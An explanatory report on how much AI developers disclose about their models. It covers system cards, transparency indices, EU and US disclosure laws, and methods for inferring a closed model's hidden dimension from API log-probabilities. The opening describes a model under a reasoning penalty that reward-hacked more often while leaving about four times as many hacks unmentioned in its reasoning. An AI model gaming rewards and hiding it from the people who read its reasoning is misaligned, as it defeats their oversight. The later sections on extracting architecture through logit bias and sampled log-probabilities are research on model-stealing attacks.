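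During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The model left about 11.2% of its hacks out of its reasoning at the start and about 36.4% by the end. If hacks also became 26% more frequent, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions.

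The account gives other developers a specific mistake to avoid and outsiders a reason to be careful about treating a model's reasoning as a record of what it did. But Google chose which mistake to describe, so readers can't tell how many others there were or whether any of them affected Gemini 4 Argon itself.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic released figures of a more technical kind. OpenAI's leaders had just proposed that companies agree on limits to AI capability, and had suggested measuring it by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has *n* tokens and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came at position *i*. The perplexity is then

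$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

If the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is plausible because reinforcement learning can make a model better at programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

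Perplexity also gives some indication of a model's size, because it tends to fall predictably as developers add parameters and training data. But a small model trained on a lot of text can match a larger one trained on less, so outsiders can't work out either quantity from perplexity alone. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, the one that divides it into fewer tokens will have the higher perplexity per token. Outsiders therefore need to know the test text and the tokenizer to compare different companies' figures.

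Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their business to investors. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Investors can sue over false statements in such filings, which is a reason to trust the filings more than a launch post. However, these figures measure only the volume of code, so they don't show how much of the engineering Claude did or how large the model is.

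### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google still hadn't published one. Google had promised to publish such information under a G7 code of conduct, and had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing". Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a card once the model was generally available. It didn't explain in either statement why it couldn't publish the results of tests it had already finished.

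Google DeepMind released the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. It explained in the card that it publishes a detailed technical report only once for each family of models. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert found the card "meager" and "worrisome".

A developer can put off publishing a model card indefinitely by calling the model experimental. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its cards, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it only as an experimental model. The list is also a poor guide to delays in publishing cards, because Google replaces a card's date when it updates the card. The date listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, more than two months after its card first appeared.

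OpenAI published no system card with GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier models, and programmers were using GPT-4.1 regardless of how it was classified. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and dated its model card 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the release that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but customers waited about six weeks for the results.

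These gaps have since closed for several important models. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it put the model on the European market.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored companies on how much they disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and an example. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies. Before publishing the scores, the team sends them to the companies, which can dispute them or disclose more.

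Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the third edition and how the method has changed since the first:

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents collected by the team | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the team collected the rest | 40.69 | 95 |

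Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on indicators that cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator covers basic information about the model: the kinds of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture. A company that describes its architecture in general terms but withholds the size hasn't disclosed all of this. Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored no points on any of the model information indicators. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but it isn't among the six because it scored at least one point in that group.

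Nine indicators concern compute. They cover the hardware and computation used to build the model, the energy use and environmental effects, and how the company divides its compute between purposes. Companies disclose little about these, and some have stopped disclosing what they used to. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours to train its model. A year later, it no longer disclosed its compute, energy use or carbon emissions.

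Twelve indicators cover data sources. For each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or generating it with other models, one indicator requires the developer to name its five main sources. In its European summary for GPT-6 Astra, published after the 2025 edition, OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and no licensed datasets. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This makes the test results, the most detailed part of the system cards, harder to trust, because a model may score well partly by having seen the answers.

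In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The large American developers were in the middle. DeepSeek publishes its models' sizes and architecture but scored 32, less than OpenAI, because it lost points elsewhere and the total gives technical details no special weight. A researcher who wants to know how many parameters a model has would learn far more from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

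The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the team changed both the indicators and the companies it scored, so the fall is not a reliable measure of change in transparency. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and set a higher standard for some of them, so the same disclosure could earn a point in 2024 and none in 2025. It also added DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), which averaged 21.5. Without these four, the 2025 mean would be about 49 and the fall roughly half as large. Even this comparison is imperfect, since the 2024 mean includes five companies that the team did not score in 2025.

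Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower the second time and two scored higher. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The large losses probably reflect some real decline, because all nine faced the same new indicators. The drops of a few points could easily come from the stricter standards.

The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. In 2024, companies' reports to the team disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this information earned about half of their points. But in 2025, only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Mistral and Anthropic were among those that stopped, so the team collected their information itself and used an AI agent to search for documents it might have missed.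 Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Writing a report brings out new facts, but companies with more to disclose may also be more willing to write one, and the scores don't show how much of the gap each effect explains.

Stanford HAI's AI Index uses a simpler measure, the number of notable models released without their training code. In its 2026 edition, that was 80 of 95. This count doesn't depend on whether a company fills in a long questionnaire, but it is coarse. It puts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights and architecture are public, in the same category as GPT-6 Astra.

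## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

Developers once published system cards by choice, but laws now require them to disclose some of the same information. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, with different disclosures required for the public, businesses that build products on the model, and regulators. California has one law about the risks of frontier models and another about training data, both in force since January 2026. A New York law takes effect in January 2027.

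### Article 53 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", which include the frontier language models on sale in Europe, and calls their developers "providers". The version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires a provider to prepare two sets of documentation. One is for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and is handed over only on request. The other is for "downstream providers", the businesses that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law. The only document it must make public is a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

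Developers' documentation for regulators must include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and data, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. The law firm Taylor Wessing also lists training compute, training time and energy consumption.

Downstream providers get less. The European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles them to information on the type, origin and curation of the training data, but not on compute or energy. It also entitles them to "the architecture and number of parameters", but Article 53 makes the duty to disclose subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, and developers have a recognized way to give a range instead of an exact number.

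A developer that releases a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. By the earlier estimate, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total would exceed the threshold if post-training added another 4%. Every provider, open or closed, must still publish a summary of the content used for training.

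### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). OpenAI states in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it has signed. In 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A provider that doesn't follow the code's rules on documentation must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

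The code comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which has a box for each audience beside every item. Only the AI Office can get the total number of parameters to two significant figures. National authorities and downstream providers get one of eight ranges, the top two being "500 billion to 1 trillion" and "more than 1 trillion". DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fall in the same range as a model ten times its size. The form has no entry for active parameters.

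All three audiences get a general description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words. The form gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, which is true of nearly every frontier language model. Regulators can also ask for about 100 words on the model's design and about 400 on the training process. These descriptions would probably be more informative than the whole training section of a typical system card, but much less informative than DeepSeek's technical report.

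The AI Office can get training compute and the amount of training data to two significant figures. National authorities get the order of magnitude of the compute and the amount of data to one significant figure. Downstream providers get neither figure, though the public summary gives a broad range for the amount of data. They learn which categories of source the model's provider used, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data, and how it processed the material. Regulators can also ask how the model's provider obtained and selected its data.

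With these figures, the AI Office could estimate the active parameter count even though the form doesn't ask for it. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives

$$N \approx \frac{C}{6D}$$

Two sample entries on the form are 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. A model with those figures would have about 270 billion active parameters, or fewer if the compute figure included a lot of post-training or the model went through its data more than once.

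National authorities could do something similar with another item, the compute a model needs for a benchmark task such as generating 100,000 tokens, which both kinds of regulator can get to two significant figures. At roughly 2*N* operations per token, a model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 9.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A national authority might therefore estimate the number of active parameters quite closely while knowing only that the total number of parameters exceeds a trillion.

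Regulators receive this information only on request. Only the AI Office can make the request, for its own work or on behalf of a national authority, and it must give a legal basis and ask only for what is strictly necessary. ETO's copy of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* has signatories reply within the period the office sets. The AI Office may therefore never have seen the parameter count of a model it supervises. If it has, Article 78 requires it to keep trade secrets confidential.

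A business that builds a product on an API should receive the information it is entitled to without having to ask. A researcher who only sends test questions to the model probably isn't a downstream provider, and so has no right to even the model's size range.

### What the public gets in Europe

In July 2025 the European Commission published the form for the public summary. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". The form is mainly meant to help copyright holders, who, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, should be able to assess what kinds of content a provider used and whether it respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. The form has no entries for parameters, architecture or compute.

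Providers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. Small companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers need to name private datasets from third parties only if these are already publicly known or the provider wants to make them known. Datasets that rightsholders license commercially come under a separate heading. A summary can therefore comply with the rules and still omit the data that competitors would most like to know about.

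OpenAI listed types of website for GPT-6 Astra, not the domains that the form requires. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 summaries when enforcement began and found that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* points out that Anthropic's summary has no information about the domains the company scraped, though Reddit sued it in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. Mistral also left out the names of its crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

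OpenAI also states that its figures for GPT-6 Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI adds data to a later release, readers may not find out from the summary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Maynard explains. The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law that delayed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Article 53. The Commission's text of the Act, which incorporates changes up to 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to that article.

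OpenAI published the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) on 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement started. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports 80 summaries, about twice as many as the group had assessed on enforcement day. The deadline probably prompted some of the additional summaries, though the group may also have searched more thoroughly. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

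The investigation will mostly affect what providers disclose about training data. Even if the AI Office made every provider fill in the form completely, the public would learn many more domain names but not the size of any model.

### California's transparency reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Few models pass this threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, would have needed about 500 billion active parameters to pass it in pretraining alone, roughly ten times as many as it has.

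The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. The report must include the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks. The report does not have to include parameter counts, architecture, compute or training data.

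A system card that contains the required information counts as a transparency report, so the law mostly requires developers to do what they already do. It would have made a difference in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, provided that the model was above the threshold. A developer can still share a model with outsiders before publishing a report if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have claimed this exception by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but the argument would have been weak because anyone could use the model.

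Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. The California office doesn't receive the technical details that the EU's AI Office can request, and business customers get nothing beyond the public report. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

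### California's training-data summaries

The other California law, AB 2013, applies to developers of any size, unlike SB 53. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post documentation about its training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification to one, available to Californians. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022.

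The law lists twelve topics for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces them. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which may be a general range), whether any of the data is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected and first used it. The law doesn't require developers to disclose parameters, architecture or compute.

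OpenAI considers a few paragraphs covering all its systems enough to meet these requirements. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names no dataset and gives the size as "trillions of tokens". OpenAI states that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. The first date is hard to reconcile with its European summary, which includes material crawled from 2013 onwards, and the second with its publication of GPT-3 in 2020. For the second date, OpenAI may have counted only systems that the California law covers.

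Inflection AI, a much smaller developer, followed the order of the statute in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). It reports using publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets. The proprietary ones include data it commissioned and "synthetic distilled data", which normally means text generated by another model. This is a little more specific than OpenAI's mention of synthetic data.

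Anthropic's summary was longer than OpenAI's, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the two and found that neither named specific datasets. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that Claude wrote Anthropic's summary, citing its headings, bullet points and other stylistic habits, and that Anthropic and its peers don't seem to take the law seriously. The style is decent evidence of who drafted the summary, but not that its contents are wrong. A similar complaint about effort could apply to OpenAI's summary, whoever wrote it.

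The law has no penalties of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), California's Unfair Competition Law is the likely means of enforcement. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

### xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

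In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that developers spend heavily to find good data sources their rivals don't use, because unusual data lets a model respond in ways that others can't. It says that information about its sources would lose its value if the state forced xAI to reveal it. xAI argues that its trade secrets are protected by the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation.

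xAI cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property of this kind. That decision also helps California. The Court held that a company had no claim over data it gave a regulator when it already knew that the regulator might disclose them. California could argue that xAI knows the terms each time it releases a new model there, though this works less well for models that came out before the law existed.

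On free speech, xAI argues that the state is compelling it to speak because of the content of its models. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. xAI also doubts that the summaries help consumers, who it says care about how a model performs. It adds that the law is too vague about which datasets it covers and how much detail is enough.

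California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product. In his brief to the appeals court, Bonta called them "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The First Amendment gives commercial speech less protection. The state also argues that people can use the summaries to compare models and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

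Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that a consumer might reasonably want to know whether a model's training included certain medical data. He thought the list of twelve topics gave developers enough guidance to answer the vagueness claim. PPC Land (2026) reported that the trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not described its secrets in enough detail. But Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, since evidence might show that such general summaries are of little use to consumers.

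xAI appealed in May, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, took California's side. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that large technology companies control information about systems that affect public debate, and that transparency laws can give some of it to users.

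At a Ninth Circuit appeals court hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only the temporary injunction.

The summaries that companies have published so far weaken both sides' arguments. xAI's own summary names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data. It seems unlikely that a rival could use this to copy Grok, and almost as unlikely that a consumer could use it to choose a model. If California demanded more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's trade secret claim would be stronger. A ruling for xAI on free speech could make it harder for any American state to require developers to publish parameter counts.

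### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the legislature did so in early 2026. The original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The amended law largely follows SB 53 and uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports about their models.

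New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report to the state within 72 hours. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, New York's does not entitle the public or the regulator to a model's parameter count, architecture or training data.

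### Federal action

The US government has tried to limit state AI laws. After President Trump issued an order in December 2025, the Justice Department set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. The Commerce Department was due to identify "onerous" laws for the task force by March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

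The Justice Department has since supported xAI in two other cases. It joined the company's suit against Colorado's AI law, alleging that the law forces developers to promote diversity policies. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The law firm adds that legislative attempts to override state laws had failed up to then. In August the department backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case would decide whether SB 53 or AB 2013 is valid.

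In June 2026 Trump signed an order on early government access to the strongest models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. This has not led to public disclosure of model details. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information even about the framework.

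### Who receives what

The EU rows in the table follow the Code of Practice and the form for public summaries.

| Law and audience | Parameters | Architecture | Training compute | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: public | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Size in one of three ranges; types of source; main domains crawled |
| EU: business customers | Range for the total | About 20 words | Nothing | Types of source and how the provider processed the data |
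| EU: national authorities, on request | Range for the total | General description and main design choices | Order of magnitude | Size to one significant figure; how the provider obtained and selected the data |
| EU: AI Office, on request | Total to two significant figures | General description and main design choices | Two significant figures | Size to two significant figures; how the provider obtained and selected the data |
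| California, SB 53: public and regulator | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| California, AB 2013: public | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | High-level summary on twelve topics |
| New York, RAISE Act: public and regulator, from 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| US order of June 2026: public | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

None of these laws makes a closed model's parameter count public.

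## Inferring architecture from token probabilities

Outsiders can measure one part of a closed model's architecture, its hidden dimension, if the API returns enough information about token probabilities. Two teams did this with OpenAI's models in early 2024, and OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs. A method from 2026 needs less information, but it costs much more and is less accurate.

### The softmax bottleneck

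A language model computes all its logits from the *d* numbers in **h** (**z** = **Wh**). GPT-4, for example, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and so produces about that many logits at each step, but they can't vary independently. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

Suppose a model has five tokens in its vocabulary, A to E, and a hidden dimension of 2. Three prompts give it the hidden lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3):

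| Token | Row of **W** | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| E | 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

An outsider who saw only the logits could work out that the column for prompt 3 is twice the column for prompt 1 plus three times the column for prompt 2. The column for any further prompt would also be a combination of those two. The rank of a set of columns is the smallest number of them needed to build all the rest by scaling and adding. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden dimension.

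With a real model, the outsider keeps adding prompts until the rank stops rising. This takes more prompts than the model's dimension, *d*, because a matrix with 1,000 columns, one per prompt, can't have a rank above 1,000 even if *d* is larger. The outsider needs logits for only slightly more than *d* tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

APIs return log-probabilities, not logits. For any one prompt, the two differ by the same amount for every token. Subtracting the prompt's average log-probability from each of its log-probabilities removes this difference. In the example, the rank is still 2 afterwards.

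### Finding the rank in noisy data

Servers round their numbers, so no column is ever an exact combination of the others. If rounding changes two logits for prompt 3, A's from 2 to 2.1 and C's from 5 to 4.9, the rank technically becomes 3.

The outsider can solve this problem with singular values, which measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, listed from largest to smallest. For the exact logits they are 9.77, 1.88 and 0. For the rounded ones they are 9.74, 1.87 and 0.035. The third value is no longer zero, but it is about 53 times smaller than the second, while the second is only about 5 times smaller than the first. The outsider finds the largest of these drops and counts the singular values before it, which again gives 2.

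Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this rule on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For five of them, their estimate was within one of the published dimension, and for LLaMA 65B it was exactly right at 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768. They traced the difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Measuring OpenAI's models

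No commercial API that the team knew of returned a full set of logits. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it also accepted a "logit bias", a number that the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens. Together these features revealed any logit relative to another. The researcher adds a large bias *B* to token *i*, which pushes it into the top five, and compares its log-probability *y* with that of a reference token *R*:

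$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a logit of 2 and "Melbourne" a logit of 0. If a user adds 10 to "Melbourne", the log-probabilities become about −0.0005 for "Melbourne" and −8.0005 for "Canberra". "Melbourne" is now 8 higher, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −2, the true gap between the logits. Each request could reveal four logits this way, and the reference token took the fifth place.

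Carlini and colleagues, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, got OpenAI's permission to try this on five models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering **W** |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
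| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct but asked the team not to publish the ones for the gpt-3.5-turbo models, which were still in use. For ada and babbage, the team also recovered the output table, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns, and later deleted the data. The team saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, because the calculations deeper in the model are not linear.

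The results for ada and babbage also support earlier guesses about their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper lists the dimensions and sizes of the whole family, and the models with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 have 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, respectively.

At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the hidden dimension of another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. They collected next-token probabilities for nearly 6,000 prompts and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They nevertheless settled on 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty data can only raise the apparent rank. If errors had corrupted 504 of the outputs, for example, a dimension of 4,096 would look like 4,600.

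Such errors are plausible, since OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different probabilities for identical requests. But the power-of-two argument is weak, because the dimensions of babbage-002 (1,536), GPT-3 (12,288) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (7,168) are not powers of two. A dimension of 4,608, which is a multiple of 128, would fit the raw reading without any errors. The 4,096 figure is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it.

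### Why the hidden dimension doesn't give the parameter count

Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of active parameters. They added that its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

Models with the same hidden dimension can have very different parameter counts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both have a hidden dimension of 4,096, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in total, about 35 times as many. Even its active count, 13 billion, is well above 8 billion. The hidden dimension measures only the model's width, and developers can stack any number of layers of that width and put any number of experts in each.

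A change in the hidden dimension is more informative because it means the provider has replaced the model. Finlayson and colleagues therefore wanted providers to keep these features so that customers could check for unannounced changes.

### How providers restricted their APIs

Carlini's team told the affected companies about the method in December 2023. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

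After the change, the method needed more requests but still worked, because logit bias is enough on its own. A user can raise a token's bias until the model produces that token instead of the most likely one. "Melbourne" overtakes "Canberra" once its bias exceeds 2, which again shows that their logits differ by 2. Carlini and colleagues needed about 3.7 requests per logit for the best version of this search, compared with 0.25 when they could also see log-probabilities.

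A provider could also disguise the model's dimension. Researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding extra columns to its output table and feeding them random noise too faint to noticeably affect its predictions. There is no evidence that any company does this, but an outsider would find it hard to rule out.

OpenAI has since gone further with its strongest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It bans log-probabilities in requests that use reasoning, and users can't turn reasoning off in either model. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so these cheaper models may still return log-probabilities. OpenAI still lists both logit bias and log-probabilities in *Create chat completion*, but warns that support depends on the model.

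Users' tests of slightly older models gave mixed results. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user turned reasoning off and got the log-probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Asking for two or more alternatives worked with GPT-5.1 but caused a server error with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though not from its mini version. These failures look more like faults than policy, because a deliberate ban would normally produce a message saying the request was not allowed.

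Google seems to have withdrawn log-probabilities from newer Gemini models. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user had been getting them from Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro until, one day, the API returned a message that the models did not support them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash. These are individual reports, but they agree about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

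### NightVision and the common set

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues published NightVision, a method for APIs that return only the log-probability of each token the model produces. It doesn't use logit bias or the probabilities of alternative tokens. It also uses response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters.

Without logit bias, a researcher learns a token's log-probability only when the model samples that token. Suppose repeated sampling produces tokens A, B and D for one prompt, A, B and E for another, and A, B and C for a third. Only A and B, the "common set", have known log-probabilities for all three prompts. The researcher can calculate singular values from their part of the table because it has no gaps. To reveal a dimension of 4,096, the common set must contain at least that many tokens, most of which a model would almost never produce in ordinary text.

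Ellis and colleagues made unlikely tokens more common in two ways. They set the temperature to 2, the highest value that most APIs allow, and they used prompts of five random characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji. What follows such a string is hard to predict, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens. With one of these prompts, the 100 most likely tokens had 68% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and only 14% at a temperature of 2. With a more predictable prompt, the top 100 still had 34% at a temperature of 2.

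The team drew up to a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts. Its program then repeatedly removed the prompt or token with the largest share of missing values until no gaps remained. The singular values of the resulting table declined gradually into the rounding noise, whereas those in Carlini's experiments dropped sharply. The program therefore looked for the point where the curve bent most and rounded the result up to a multiple of 128.

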